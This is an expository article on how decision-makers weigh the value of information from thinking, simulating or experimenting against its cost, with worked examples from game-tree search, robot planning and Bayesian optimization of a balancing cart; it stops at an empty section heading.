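# Simulate, Compute or Experiment: How Agents Weigh the Information Each Gives Against Its Cost

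## Learning before deciding by thinking, simulating or testing

Someone who has to choose without knowing the outcome can often learn something first. A chess player can study the position for another minute, an engineer can simulate a bridge on a computer before building it, and a drug company can test a drug on a few hundred patients. Each of these takes time, money or energy, so the decision-maker also has to decide whether to learn more, by which method, and when to stop and act.

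In decision theory, an *agent* is whatever makes the choice, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. An *experiment* is an action that an agent takes in the real system at least partly to observe its result. A *simulator* is a program that predicts what a system would do without running that system. Running a simulator is a kind of thinking, since the agent works only on material it already has, and much of the theory treats simulation and reflection alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces computer simulation to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War.

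### What an observation is worth

Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a new design that it thinks has a 0.4 probability of working. Launching earns 100 if the design works and loses 100 if it fails, and not launching earns 0. The expected value of launching immediately is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the best decision given what the company knows now is not to launch.

Suppose the company can run a perfect test, a full trial that always shows whether the design works. With probability 0.4 the trial succeeds, and the company launches the design and earns 100. With probability 0.6 it fails, and the company drops the design and earns 0. The expected payoff with the trial is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, compared with 0 without it, so the trial is worth 40. If it costs 25, the net gain is 15.

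The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this way of pricing knowledge in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", whose example was a building firm wondering what to pay for a look at the lowest rival bid. Howard's *value of information* is the expected value of the best decision after the observation, minus the value of the best decision now:

value of information = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

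The sum runs over the possible results y, each maximum runs over the available acts a, and EU(a | y) is the expected utility of an act (its average payoff, weighted by probability) once the agent has seen y. On the left, the maximum is inside the sum because the agent chooses after seeing the result, while on the right the agent chooses without seeing it. The 40 is also the most that any test, calculation or simulation of this design can be worth to the company, because none can be worth more than a perfect answer.

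Before subtracting its cost, the value of information cannot be negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) gives a very short proof. After the observation, the agent could ignore the result and act as it would have anyway, which does as well on average as deciding now. Picking the best act for each result does at least as well as that. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the theorem in 1967, but several people had found it before him. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it back through Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Several of them wanted to know why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when one based on less can be just as correctly calculated. By the theorem, the better-informed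 probability leads to decisions that are at least as good on average.

The value can be zero, though. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds that this happens when every result would lead to the same act, or when the agent is already certain what the result will be. Suppose someone offers the company a crude simulator that gives the right answer 55% of the time. A favourable result would raise the probability that the design works from 0.4 to about 0.45. That is real information, but launching would still lose money on average, so the company would stay out whatever the simulator predicted and should pay nothing for it. (In this example a simulator has to be right more than 60% of the time before it is worth anything.)

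This makes the amount of information a poor guide to what to investigate. Tuisov constructs problems in which the observation that removes the most uncertainty has only a tiny fraction of the decision value of the best one available. Uncertainty removed and decision value coincide when the agent's only task is to state probabilities that are scored by a logarithmic rule, but most decisions aren't like that.

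Good's theorem also has conditions. Making the observation must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs properly and then act on them. The theorem depends on the theory of rational choice as well. Skyrms notes that it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is a sign of, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible decision theories for such agents. These limits don't affect a company that has definite probabilities and can run a trial without destroying its only prototype.

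### How a calculation can inform

Unlike a trial, a calculation brings in nothing from outside, so by the classical measures of information it is worth nothing to an agent that already holds all the premises. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this paradox in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In Claude Shannon's information theory, no deterministic process can add information to its input. Yet AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games using only the rules and its own play, gained superhuman skill, stored in a large neural network, although by the classical measures it learned almost nothing.

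Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would see every consequence of the rules of chess as plainly as the rules themselves. Those consequences are less plain to an observer with limited computing power, so what counts as information depends on how much computing the observer can do. For example, a short seed fixes the entire output of a pseudorandom number generator, but if the generator is good, an observer without the seed cannot tell that output from coin flips in any feasible amount of time.

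An agent can assign probabilities to a result it hasn't yet computed, just as it can to a face-down card. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) turned this idea into a working method. Its example is a computer assistant in an intensive care unit. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has difficulty breathing, and someone has to decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. She needs it at once if her breathing is failing, but otherwise it may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. Her symptoms and the program's medical knowledge, a network of 37 linked variables, determine a probability of respiratory failure, but computing it takes time. In the meantime the program has upper and lower bounds on the probability, and in a typical run on a 1980s computer the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds.

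The ventilator becomes the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure reaches some threshold. More computing could change the decision while the bounds on that probability lie on either side of the threshold, but not once both are on the same side. Delay also matters because treatment does less good the longer a patient in respiratory failure waits for it. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample runs that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

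The *value of computation* is the value of information produced by the agent's own computing. Horvitz and colleagues define it net of the cost of computing, and have the program stop and act once it is no longer positive. Other writers define it before costs. Skyrms shows that Good's guarantee, applied to the value before costs, extends to pure thought, provided that the agent regards the thinking as a genuine way of learning. This requires that the agent's current probability for a claim, given that it will end up believing the claim to degree 0.7, is 0.7. An agent that expects to reason itself into unjustified beliefs fails this condition and may be better off not thinking.

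The full value of a computation is hard to work out because part of it can come from the computations that follow. A common shortcut is the *one-step value* (or myopic value), which is the computation's value if the agent had to decide immediately afterwards. It is far easier to calculate but can leave out much of the full value. Suppose the company's simulator is right 60% of the time, with independent errors on each run. One favourable run raises the probability that the design works from 0.4 to 0.5, where launching is worth 0, the same as staying out. The one-step value of a run is therefore zero. Two favourable runs raise the probability to 0.6, where launching is worth 20. This happens with probability 0.24, so a pair of runs is worth 4.8 before costs.

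*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a tournament chess player who thinks a pawn move is probably best. The player could check that move further, examine the bishop move that seems next best, search for moves not yet considered, or save the clock time for later in the game. Metareasoning also takes computation, and doing it perfectly can use more computation than it saves, so game-playing programs use approximate methods to choose their computations.

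### What a simulation leaves out

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's narrow sense, a computer simulation steps through an approximate version of a mathematical model to see how the model behaves. Its output follows from what people put in, including the theory, the shortcuts and any programming errors. The output can still be informative because, as Roush (2017) points out in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* against the view that simulation is mere calculation, a set of assumptions can contain information that nobody knows.

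An experiment can reveal something that nobody built into it. Roush develops the contrast using experiments from around 1909, in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden shot alpha particles (helium atoms stripped of their electrons) at gold foil a few atoms thick. Some of the particles bounced almost straight back. Physicists did not yet know how positive charge was distributed inside the atom, but Geiger and Marsden didn't need to know, because the charge in the foil deflected the particles regardless and a screen around the foil recorded where they landed.

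An imaginary programmer of the same date, with a powerful computer and the same knowledge, would have to put some distribution of charge into the program to get any output. Spreading the charge evenly through the atom, as J. J. Thomson did, would produce one pattern of deflections, and packing it into a nucleus, as Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911, would produce another. Running both would show what each hypothesis implies, but not which is true of gold.

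The philosophers Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg dispute that experiments have an advantage simply because they are experiments. They point to the weather and to black holes, where a good simulation can beat any experiment that people are able to do. Roush replies by limiting the claim to cases where an experiment and a simulation address the same question, the people running them have the same background knowledge, and something unknown to them affects the answer. If the investigators already understand everything that matters to the result, the experiment has no advantage. That seems right, but the objection still matters for an agent with a decision to make, because an experiment that it cannot perform or afford has no value to it, however much the result would reveal.

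Experiments also require an inference, because the thing tested is rarely the thing the agent cares about. Roush argues that sharing a material isn't enough to justify this inference; the two things must belong to the same kind in the respects that matter. Lavender jadeite is a better guide to the density of green jadeite than green nephrite is, though the two green stones look more alike. Similarly, a company that tests a hand-built prototype may learn little about the products its production line will make. (The launch example avoids this problem by assuming a perfect test.) Some experiments only substitute for a calculation. John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, observed that physicists had to run many difficult experiments just to establish facts that ought in principle to follow from theory. Simulations later replaced some of these experiments.

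Simulation has limits even where the theory is good. Computing power restricts how much detail a program can include, so climate modellers use simpler formulas for processes too small or complex to represent directly. Running a simulator more often doesn't reduce model error, the systematic difference between its output and what happens, although statisticians can estimate some of that error from real trials. Even a perfect model can give wrong results if its starting conditions aren't known exactly, and in chaotic systems a tiny error in them grows until a detailed forecast is useless.

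### Simulating first and testing second

Return to the company, and give it a better simulator. This one costs 1 to run and is right 80% of the time, whether the design works or not. The probabilities of the four combinations are:

| | Design works | Design fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Unfavourable result | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.56 |

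After a favourable result, the design works with probability 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and launching has an expected value of about 45. After an unfavourable result, the probability is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14, and the company does not launch. Before the simulator is run, the expected value of launching only after a favourable result is 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 100 = 20, or 19 after subtracting the cost of the run. This is more than the 15 netted by the test, which is perfectly accurate but more expensive.

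The company can also run the simulator first and then decide whether to buy the test. If the simulator's result is favourable, launching at once is worth about 45. Paying for the test and launching only if the design passes is worth about 73 − 25 = 48, so the test is worth buying. If the result is unfavourable, the test would bring in only about 14 on average, less than its price, and the company should drop the design. Under this plan the company launches only when the simulator's result is favourable and the design works, which earns 0.32 × 100 = 32 on average. It always pays 1 for the simulator and pays 25 for the test with probability 0.44, an average of 11. The net is 32 − 1 − 11 = 20.

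Most of the gain over testing alone comes from buying fewer tests. The ranking depends on the price of the test. If the test cost less than about 16, the company should skip the simulator and just test. If it cost more than about 27, the company should launch after a favourable simulation without testing.

Now suppose that the result is favourable and a manager asks for a second run. If the simulator's errors are systematic, because its equations leave out something like a seal that stiffens in the cold, the second run will repeat the first answer, whether or not it was right. The company already knows what the result will be, so the run is worth nothing and still costs 1. Even after a thousand runs, the probability that the design works would still be 0.73. Repeated runs would help if their errors were independent. A majority vote over nine runs would then be right about 98% of the time,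 and using that vote to decide whether to launch would net about 29, compared with 20 for a single run followed by a physical test if the result is favourable.

The 80% figure is a belief about the simulator, and rerunning the simulator can't check it. If the true figure is 55%, the probability that a design works and gets a favourable result is 0.22, and the probability that it fails but still gets one is 0.27. A company that launches on favourable results then averages 22 − 27 − 1 = −6, which is worse than never having bought the simulator. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns what an agent expects by its own probabilities. Adding a physical test after a favourable result looked only slightly better than simulating alone, 20 against 19. With the bad simulator, that plan still averages 22 − 1 − 0.49 × 25 = 8.75, because the test stops every launch that would have failed.

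## A game-playing program that decides how long to search

A program that plays chess or Othello has a perfect simulator of the game, because the rules determine which position follows each move. Experiments couldn't teach it anything more about the rules. Its only difficulty is that computing takes time. It can't follow every line of play to the end, so it has to choose which lines to follow and when to stop and move. Language models that budget their own reasoning face a related choice, but games came first and are easier to analyse.

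### Searching a game tree

The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. A classical program extends the tree a few moves ahead and scores each position at the end with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among its branches if it is the program's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The resulting score for each branch at the root is the program's estimate of what that move is worth.

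Alpha-beta search, the standard method, saves work by skipping branches that can't change the result of a search to a given depth. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 5, and then finds that a second move allows a reply that brings the score down to 3. The second move is worth at most 3, so the program can ignore the opponent's other replies to it. But in its basic form alpha-beta searches all the remaining branches to the same depth, and spends as long on an obvious recapture as on a hard choice.

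### Giving each step of search a price

I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose its computations by how much they could be expected to improve its move. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned the idea into a working program for Othello. They treated a step of search as a decision, like a move on the board. Each step uses up time, and they estimated the step's value with the one-step shortcut, which assumes the program will move immediately afterwards.

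Say that the best move so far has a score of 5 and a rival has a score of 3. A further step of search below the rival is worth something only if it could lift the rival above 5. If the step is equally likely to leave the rival at 0, 3 or 6, the program gains 1 point a third of the time, so the step is worth 0.33. If the possible results are 2, 3 and 4, it is worth nothing. In general, with α for the score of the current best move and p(x) for the probability density of the rival's new score,

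value of the step = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α

Searching further below the current best move also has value, because the program might find that the move is worse than the second-best one. The probabilities come from statistics on many Othello positions. Before calculating these values, the program runs quick tests to discard positions whose scores could not affect its choice. It then repeatedly takes the search step whose value most exceeds a penalty for the time it takes, and makes its move when no step's value exceeds that penalty.

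In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, first presented in 1990, Russell (2013) refined the method so that the program could examine the replies to a move one at a time instead of all together. Russell played the new program against alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function, after adjusting how heavily the new program counted time against further search so that it played at least as well.

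| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, new program to alpha-beta | Positions examined by new program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8–8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6–2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the deeper alpha-beta search, the new program examined about one-sixtieth as many positions. This count somewhat understates the program's work, because it leaves out the time spent estimating values. Eight games are too few to show that the new program was the stronger player. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, alpha-beta and its variants have continued to dominate Othello programs.

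### Stopping as one of the actions

The rule that Russell and Wefald used approximates the solution to the full problem of choosing computations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) set out that problem in *Selecting Computations*, work first presented in 2012, and call it the metalevel decision problem. Its states are the results that the program has obtained so far, and its actions are the available computations plus "stop". Each computation adds a result and subtracts c from the program's utility. Stopping ends the problem and gives the program the expected utility of the best move, given the results so far.

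Write V(s) for what the program can expect to earn, net of further computing, from state s onwards if it chooses perfectly. Then

V(s) = max{ max EU(a | s), max [ Σ P(y | s, k) × V(s + y) − c ] }

The first inner maximum is over moves a and gives the payoff from stopping. The second is over computations k. For each computation, the sum averages over the possible results y, and s + y is the state after the program adds that result to its list. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it. The full value of a computation, after subtracting its cost, is its term in square brackets minus the payoff from stopping now. The one-step value uses the payoff from stopping at s + y in place of V(s + y).

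Tuisov writes the equation in terms of losses and lets the cost differ from one computation to the next. If computing has a hard limit instead of a cost, the amount left becomes part of the state. Programmers often rank computations by value per unit of cost, but Tuisov points out that neither version of the problem justifies this in general. If the number of possible computations and results is finite, one can solve the equation by working backwards from the last possible step, but a real game has far too many lists of results for that.

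### Why one-step estimates stop too early

A small example shows how much the shortcut can miss. A program must choose between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program initially treats every probability of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can run simulated trials of the risky option, each of which succeeds with the option's true probability.

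Before any trials, the risky option is worth 0.5, the same as the sure one. After s successes in n trials, the program estimates the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A success on the first trial raises the estimate to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. The program takes the risky option after a success and the sure one after a failure, for an average of ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.583. This is 0.083 more than it would get without the trial, before subtracting the trial's cost.

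If the sure option is instead worth 0.7, one success still raises the estimate only to 0.667, so the program would take the sure option whatever the trial's result. The one-step value is therefore zero, and a program that relies on it will take the 0.7 without running any trials, however little computing time they need.

But two successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.75. This happens with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ and gains the program 0.05, so a plan of up to two trials is worth 0.0167. The program can stop if the first trial fails, so it runs 1.5 trials on average, and the plan is worth starting if each trial costs less than about 0.011. Allowing a third trial after two successes raises this limit to nearly 0.014, because the program would return to the sure option if that trial failed. Learning the exact success rate would be worth 0.045, which is the most the program can lose here by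 following the one-step rule.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would continue computing, the best policy would too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping now is right if the rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computing could lead to. In the example with 0.7, the rule would stop at the start but would run another trial after one success, so the second result doesn't apply.

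### How long the best policy can run

Hay and colleagues show that the best policy's total computing cost can't exceed the value of perfect information on average, so its expected number of computations is at most that value divided by the cost of each one. If each trial in the 0.7 example costs 0.005, the limit is 0.045/0.005, or 9 trials on average. For problems with one sure option and one with an unknown success rate, they also find an absolute maximum. After many trials, one more result hardly changes the estimate, so the benefit of another trial is less than its cost. If the sure option is worth λ and each trial costs c, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials, which is 39 in this example.

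Hay and colleagues give a simple example of a problem in which the best policy has no maximum number of trials. The sure option pays 0.5, and the risky one has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If a trial costs 0.006, the best policy is to continue until one count leads the other by two. The chance that two trials give one success and one failure is 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but this doesn't affect the argument). The odds are then back to their starting value, so if the program was right to continue at the start, it should continue again.

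So no number of trials is certain to be enough, although the probability that the program never stops is zero. About one run in 85,000 is still tied after 28 trials. By then the program has spent 0.168, which is more than the largest possible difference between the two options. It should still continue, because it can't get the 0.168 back and the next trial is worth as much as the first.

The value of investigating one option can also depend on what the others are worth. In another of their examples, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the program can find out either value at a cost of 0.2. If the fallback is a sure 0, it should investigate A first, because B already looks best and the program would have nothing much better to switch to if B turned out to be worth only 0.25. If the fallback is a sure 1, it should investigate B first, because it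 could switch to the fallback if B was worth only 0.25. A method that scores each option separately and always investigates the one with the highest score therefore can't choose correctly in both cases.

Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise called the blinkered policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but only at one option at a time. It is exactly right in the 0.7 example because only one option there is uncertain. On simulated problems with 25 options of unknown success rate, it did better than all the other methods they tested over a wide range of penalties for each trial. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change the choice.

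### Simulated losses cost nothing extra

In Go, people found it hard to write a good evaluation function, and programs turned to a different kind of search. *Monte Carlo tree search* plays a game out from some position with quick, often random moves and records who won. After thousands of these simulated games, the program has an average result for each move. It has to decide where in the tree to start each one, and a widely used rule called UCT starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

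average result so far + b × √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move there, and b is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.

UCT borrows this formula from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, so it makes sense to avoid machines that have done badly. Hay and colleagues point out that for a search program, a simulated loss takes as much computing time as a simulated win and does no other harm. A rule designed for gamblers therefore makes the program re-examine poor-looking moves too rarely. It also doesn't specify when to stop searching, because the gambler never has to stop.

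To test this, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it chose among moves at the root by estimated decision value and used UCT deeper in the tree. It stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below one millionth, a threshold they had picked in calibration games, and saved the rest of its allowance for later moves. On a 9×9 board with an allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against ordinary UCT, which could also save simulations. The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher allowances. They explain that with few simulations, stopping early leads to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations add little. They used a fairly simple version of Pachi, so the result is evidence about UCT, not about the best Go programs of the time.

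Their method still estimated value only for the move about to be played. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extended the calculation to later moves and later computing. In their illustration, one room contains two boxes of money and another contains five. You choose a room, then open one box and keep what is inside. The rooms are equally good if you must choose the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look into all the boxes before choosing one. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two boxes averages 67 and the best of five averages 83. A search program that judges a move only by its best-looking continuation treats the rooms as equal, although it will have time to compute again after the move.

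Sezener and Dayan calculate two limits on the value of each move, and the true value lies between them. For the first, they assume the program will do no more computing after the move. For the second, they assume it will resolve all uncertainty before its next choice. In tests on a small version of peg solitaire, a program that chose simulations by the first limit did best when it could run only a few. With many simulations, a program that used the second limit did as well as one that used the strongest rival method. Calculating the limits takes a lot of computation, though, and Sezener and Dayan conclude that it may be worth doing only when each simulation does too.

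### Why not just reduce uncertainty?

Since decision value is hard to compute, a program might instead run whichever computation is expected to remove the most uncertainty. Both methods choose the same computation when the program only has to state probabilities that are scored by a logarithmic rule. Tuisov gives a short proof. A program that gave probability q to the true answer loses −log q, so the expected loss of its best forecast equals the entropy of its beliefs, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The one-step value of a computation is then the entropy it is expected to remove.

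In other tasks, the reduction in uncertainty can differ greatly from the reduction in expected loss. Tuisov shows this with a program that has to guess two unrelated yes-or-no facts and can compute one of them. Suppose the first fact is as uncertain as a coin toss, and a wrong guess loses 0.002. The second is "no" with probability 0.9, and a wrong guess loses 1. Computing the first removes 1 bit of uncertainty and reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. Computing the second removes only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A program that chooses the computation that removes the most uncertainty picks the first, which reduces the expected loss by only a hundredth as much. Making the first loss smaller can make this ratio arbitrarily small.

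If the loss can't exceed L and depends only on the facts whose uncertainty the program is measuring, the one-step value of a computation is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information it provides in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). With L = 1, a computation that provides 0.02 nats can't be worth more than 0.1. A program can therefore discard computations with low information scores, but a high score isn't enough reason to choose one.

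Tuisov also shows how UCT relates to decision value. Tuisov starts with the exact one-step value of a simulation for the choice at the root, then counts only the simulation's effect on the choice at each position it passes through, and finally replaces the expected improvement there with an optimistic guess at how good each move might be. The resulting formula is quick to compute, but it leaves out how far apart the moves at the root are in value and whether a discovery deep in the tree would ever affect them.

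### Reasoning about reasoning

Metareasoning takes computation too, so a program that did it perfectly would have to decide whether it was worth doing, then whether making that decision was worthwhile, and so on. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) shows that this regress is a practical problem. It considers a program that can pause its planning at any point and act on the best plan it has. Choosing perfectly between planning and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. That is a modest increase by the standards of complexity theory, but it still adds computation, and setting up the choice may involve finishing the very planning the program was deciding whether to continue. Thorstad (2022) describes the same regress in philosophical theories of rational choice for limited minds, where each attempt to account for the effort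 of deciding creates a further decision.

In practice, designers stop the regress by making the top level use very little computation. One way is to use the one-step value, and another is to work out a stopping rule in advance, as Horvitz and Breese (1990) did in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. They suppose that an answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so that its value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), while each second of delay subtracts c. The best time to stop is when the answer's rate of improvement has fallen to c, at t = ln(k/c)/k. For k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, it falls to 2.23 seconds. Applying the formula takes the same short time for every problem, 0.01 seconds in their example, so there is no point in deliberating about whether to use it. The designer does need a rough estimate of k from experience with similar problems.

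A program can also learn from practice how to choose its computations. The method in *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) uses the fact that the value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. In the example with 0.7, these bounds are 0 and 0.045. The method tries different weights for such quantities on practice problems and keeps the weights that work best.

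Stuart Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argues that designers should instead aim for the program that does best in the environments it is meant for, out of the finite number that a computer with finite speed and memory can run. He calls this bounded optimality. It removes the regress from the definition, because designers judge the whole program by its results, including any time it wastes thinking about its own thinking. The definition doesn't provide a way to find that program, so designers still rely on approximations like the ones above.

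### Planning while the world moves on

A chess position stays the same while the program thinks, apart from the clock, but a drone has to fight the wind or drift with it. Lin and colleagues represent thinking as an action that does nothing in the world except let time pass, with whatever penalties and changes that brings. They tested a one-step rule on simulated agents crossing a windy grid. When thinking was penalized ten times as heavily at the starting point as elsewhere, the agent moved off quickly and did its thinking where the penalty was lower. The rule did much worse when the wind carried the agent along as it thought. In one layout, almost every wind blew away from the goal, and a good agent would think for one to three steps and then go. The one-step agent sometimes thought for longer and drifted into a place it had never been, so it had to think again and drifted further.

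*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to cross a radioactive area. The robot can stop anywhere to improve its route, but it absorbs radiation while it plans as well as while it moves. In the most radioactive places, its movements fail up to three quarters of the time. Budd and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 randomly generated maps to decide at each step whether the robot should plan or move, then tested it on 1,000 new maps. Training the network is slow, but once it is trained, the robot needs very little time to choose between planning and moving.

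They measured how much more radiation the robot absorbed than it would have on the best possible route with no time spent planning. This excess was 2.4 times as large with the one-step rule of Lin and colleagues as with the trained network, and 2.9 times as large with a controller that could plan only at the start. The one-step rule compares planning here with moving now, and can't account for the fact that the robot would absorb less radiation while planning a few squares further on. On one of the test maps, the trained robot planned briefly at the start, walked to a spot with little radiation, planned for longer there, and stopped to plan only once more on an 80-step journey.

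In a second set of tests, a simulated car could head for a near finish line that might be blocked or a far one that was certainly open. It had to drive to the near line to find out whether it was blocked. The sensible approach is to make a rough plan for reaching the near line, and to work out the harder route to the far one only if needed. The trained controller did plan for longer on runs with an obstacle. Its excess cost was again the lowest, while the one-step rule's was 37% higher and that of planning only at the start was 30% higher. Driving up to the line is a small experiment, because the car gets information that it couldn't get by planning. The planner otherwise had a perfect model of its surroundings, which the designer of a physical robot can't count on.

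## A balancing robot tuned with a simulator and with real trials

A physical robot rarely comes with a perfect simulator, and every real trial takes time and wears the machine. In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) studied this problem on a small motorized laboratory cart with a hinged pole that falls over unless the cart keeps moving to stay beneath it. A balancing attempt took about 1 second in the manufacturer's simulation and 30 seconds on the real machine, but the simulated scores were consistently too good. Marco and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses which controller to try next and whether to try it in simulation or on the machine.

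Each controller sets the motor's voltage from four measurements: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds the results. Marco and colleagues used a standard method from control theory to derive the four multipliers from two settings, so the algorithm had to search over only two numbers. They scored each controller by its *cost*, which rises as the cart and pole stray from their resting position and as the motor uses more voltage. A controller that broke the safety limits got a fixed cost of 0.06 on the machine or 0.04 in simulation.

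### Predicting the results of untried settings

Trying 50 values of each setting in every combination would take 2,500 trials, or about 21 hours of balancing. *Bayesian optimization* needs far fewer trials. It fits a probabilistic surrogate model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next trial, adds the new result and repeats.

The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown costs of all possible controllers as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before seeing any data, the user specifies the expected cost of each controller, how uncertain that expectation is, and how strongly the costs of any two controllers are correlated. A function called the kernel sets these correlations, which are normally high for controllers with similar settings.

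Suppose, in convenient units, that every controller has an expected cost of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 100. A trial of one controller gives a cost of 30. For a neighbour whose cost has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and ignoring measurement noise,

new expected cost = 50 + 0.8 × (30 − 50) = 34

new variance = 100 × (1 − 0.8²) = 36

The neighbour now looks promising, and the standard deviation of its cost has fallen from 10 to 6. For a distant controller with a correlation of 0.1, the expected cost falls only to 48 and the standard deviation hardly changes. The same principle applies with many results, but the calculation uses matrices.

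The algorithm also needs a rule for choosing the next trial. If it always tried the controller with the best predicted performance, it could get stuck near the first decent one. Marco and colleagues started from Entropy Search, which uses the surrogate to estimate the probability that each controller is the best. It then runs the trial with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of these probabilities.

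### Giving the simulator an error term

To include the simulator, Marco and colleagues wrote the real cost of a controller with settings θ as

J(θ) = J_sim(θ) + J_err(θ)

where J_sim is the simulated cost and J_err is the simulator's error. Each term has its own Gaussian process, and because the two are independent, their variances add. In the example above, the variance of 100 might consist of 64 for the simulated cost and 36 for the error. Simulating a controller reveals J_sim and brings the variance of its real cost down to 36, and no number of further simulations can bring it any lower. A real trial measures the sum directly, so apart from noise it removes all of the uncertainty about that controller.

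Real trials also make the simulations more useful. If a controller does worse on the robot than in simulation, the algorithm predicts a similar gap for controllers with similar settings and corrects their simulated results accordingly.

By the variances that Marco and colleagues print for the robot, the simulated cost accounts for only 4% of the initial uncertainty about the real cost. An algorithm that simply chose the most informative evaluation would never simulate, since a real trial of the same controller always reveals more. They therefore divided the expected reduction in entropy by the effort of obtaining it, and had the algorithm choose the settings and the source i (simulation or machine) that maximize

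E[ΔH_i(θ)] / t_i

where ΔH_i is the reduction in entropy and t_i is the effort, here 1 second or 30. Suppose the best available simulation should remove 0.05 bits and the best real trial 0.9 bits, which is 0.03 bits per second. The algorithm simulates. Once the best remaining simulation is expected to remove only 0.02 bits, it switches to the machine. Entropy is a stand-in for decision value and can mislead in the way the previous section described, for instance by rewarding trials that only distinguish between two equally good controllers.

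Modelling a simulator's error is an older idea. In 2000, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan used Gaussian processes to combine computer codes of different accuracy, and related methods now help to calibrate large physics codes. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016) point out in *Multi-Information Source Optimization* that the early models required the sources to be ranked by accuracy. Those models assumed that once the user knew the accurate code's output for a design, the less accurate codes could add nothing about that design. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier drop this requirement and give each source its own error term, which can vary from one design to another. They also allow the errors of different sources to be correlated, as they might be for two simulators that solve the same approximate equations or two experiments in the same laboratory.

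Their algorithm uses decision value instead of entropy, picking the design and source with the largest expected increase in the value of the best-looking design per unit of cost. In one test it set stock levels for eight parts that go into five products. The three sources cost 0.5, 3.9 and 17.1 per call, and the cheapest came from a different simulator than the other two. The cheapest source's profit estimates were off by about 5% of the best achievable profit on average, and sometimes by over 25%. The algorithm nevertheless relied almost entirely on it for the first 60 to 80 steps, then made about ten calls to the middle source. It spent 6.3% as much on calls as one rival method needed for a comparable result. However, the test treated the most expensive simulation as the truth, so the errors were only differences between one program and another.

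### Ten runs on the real machine

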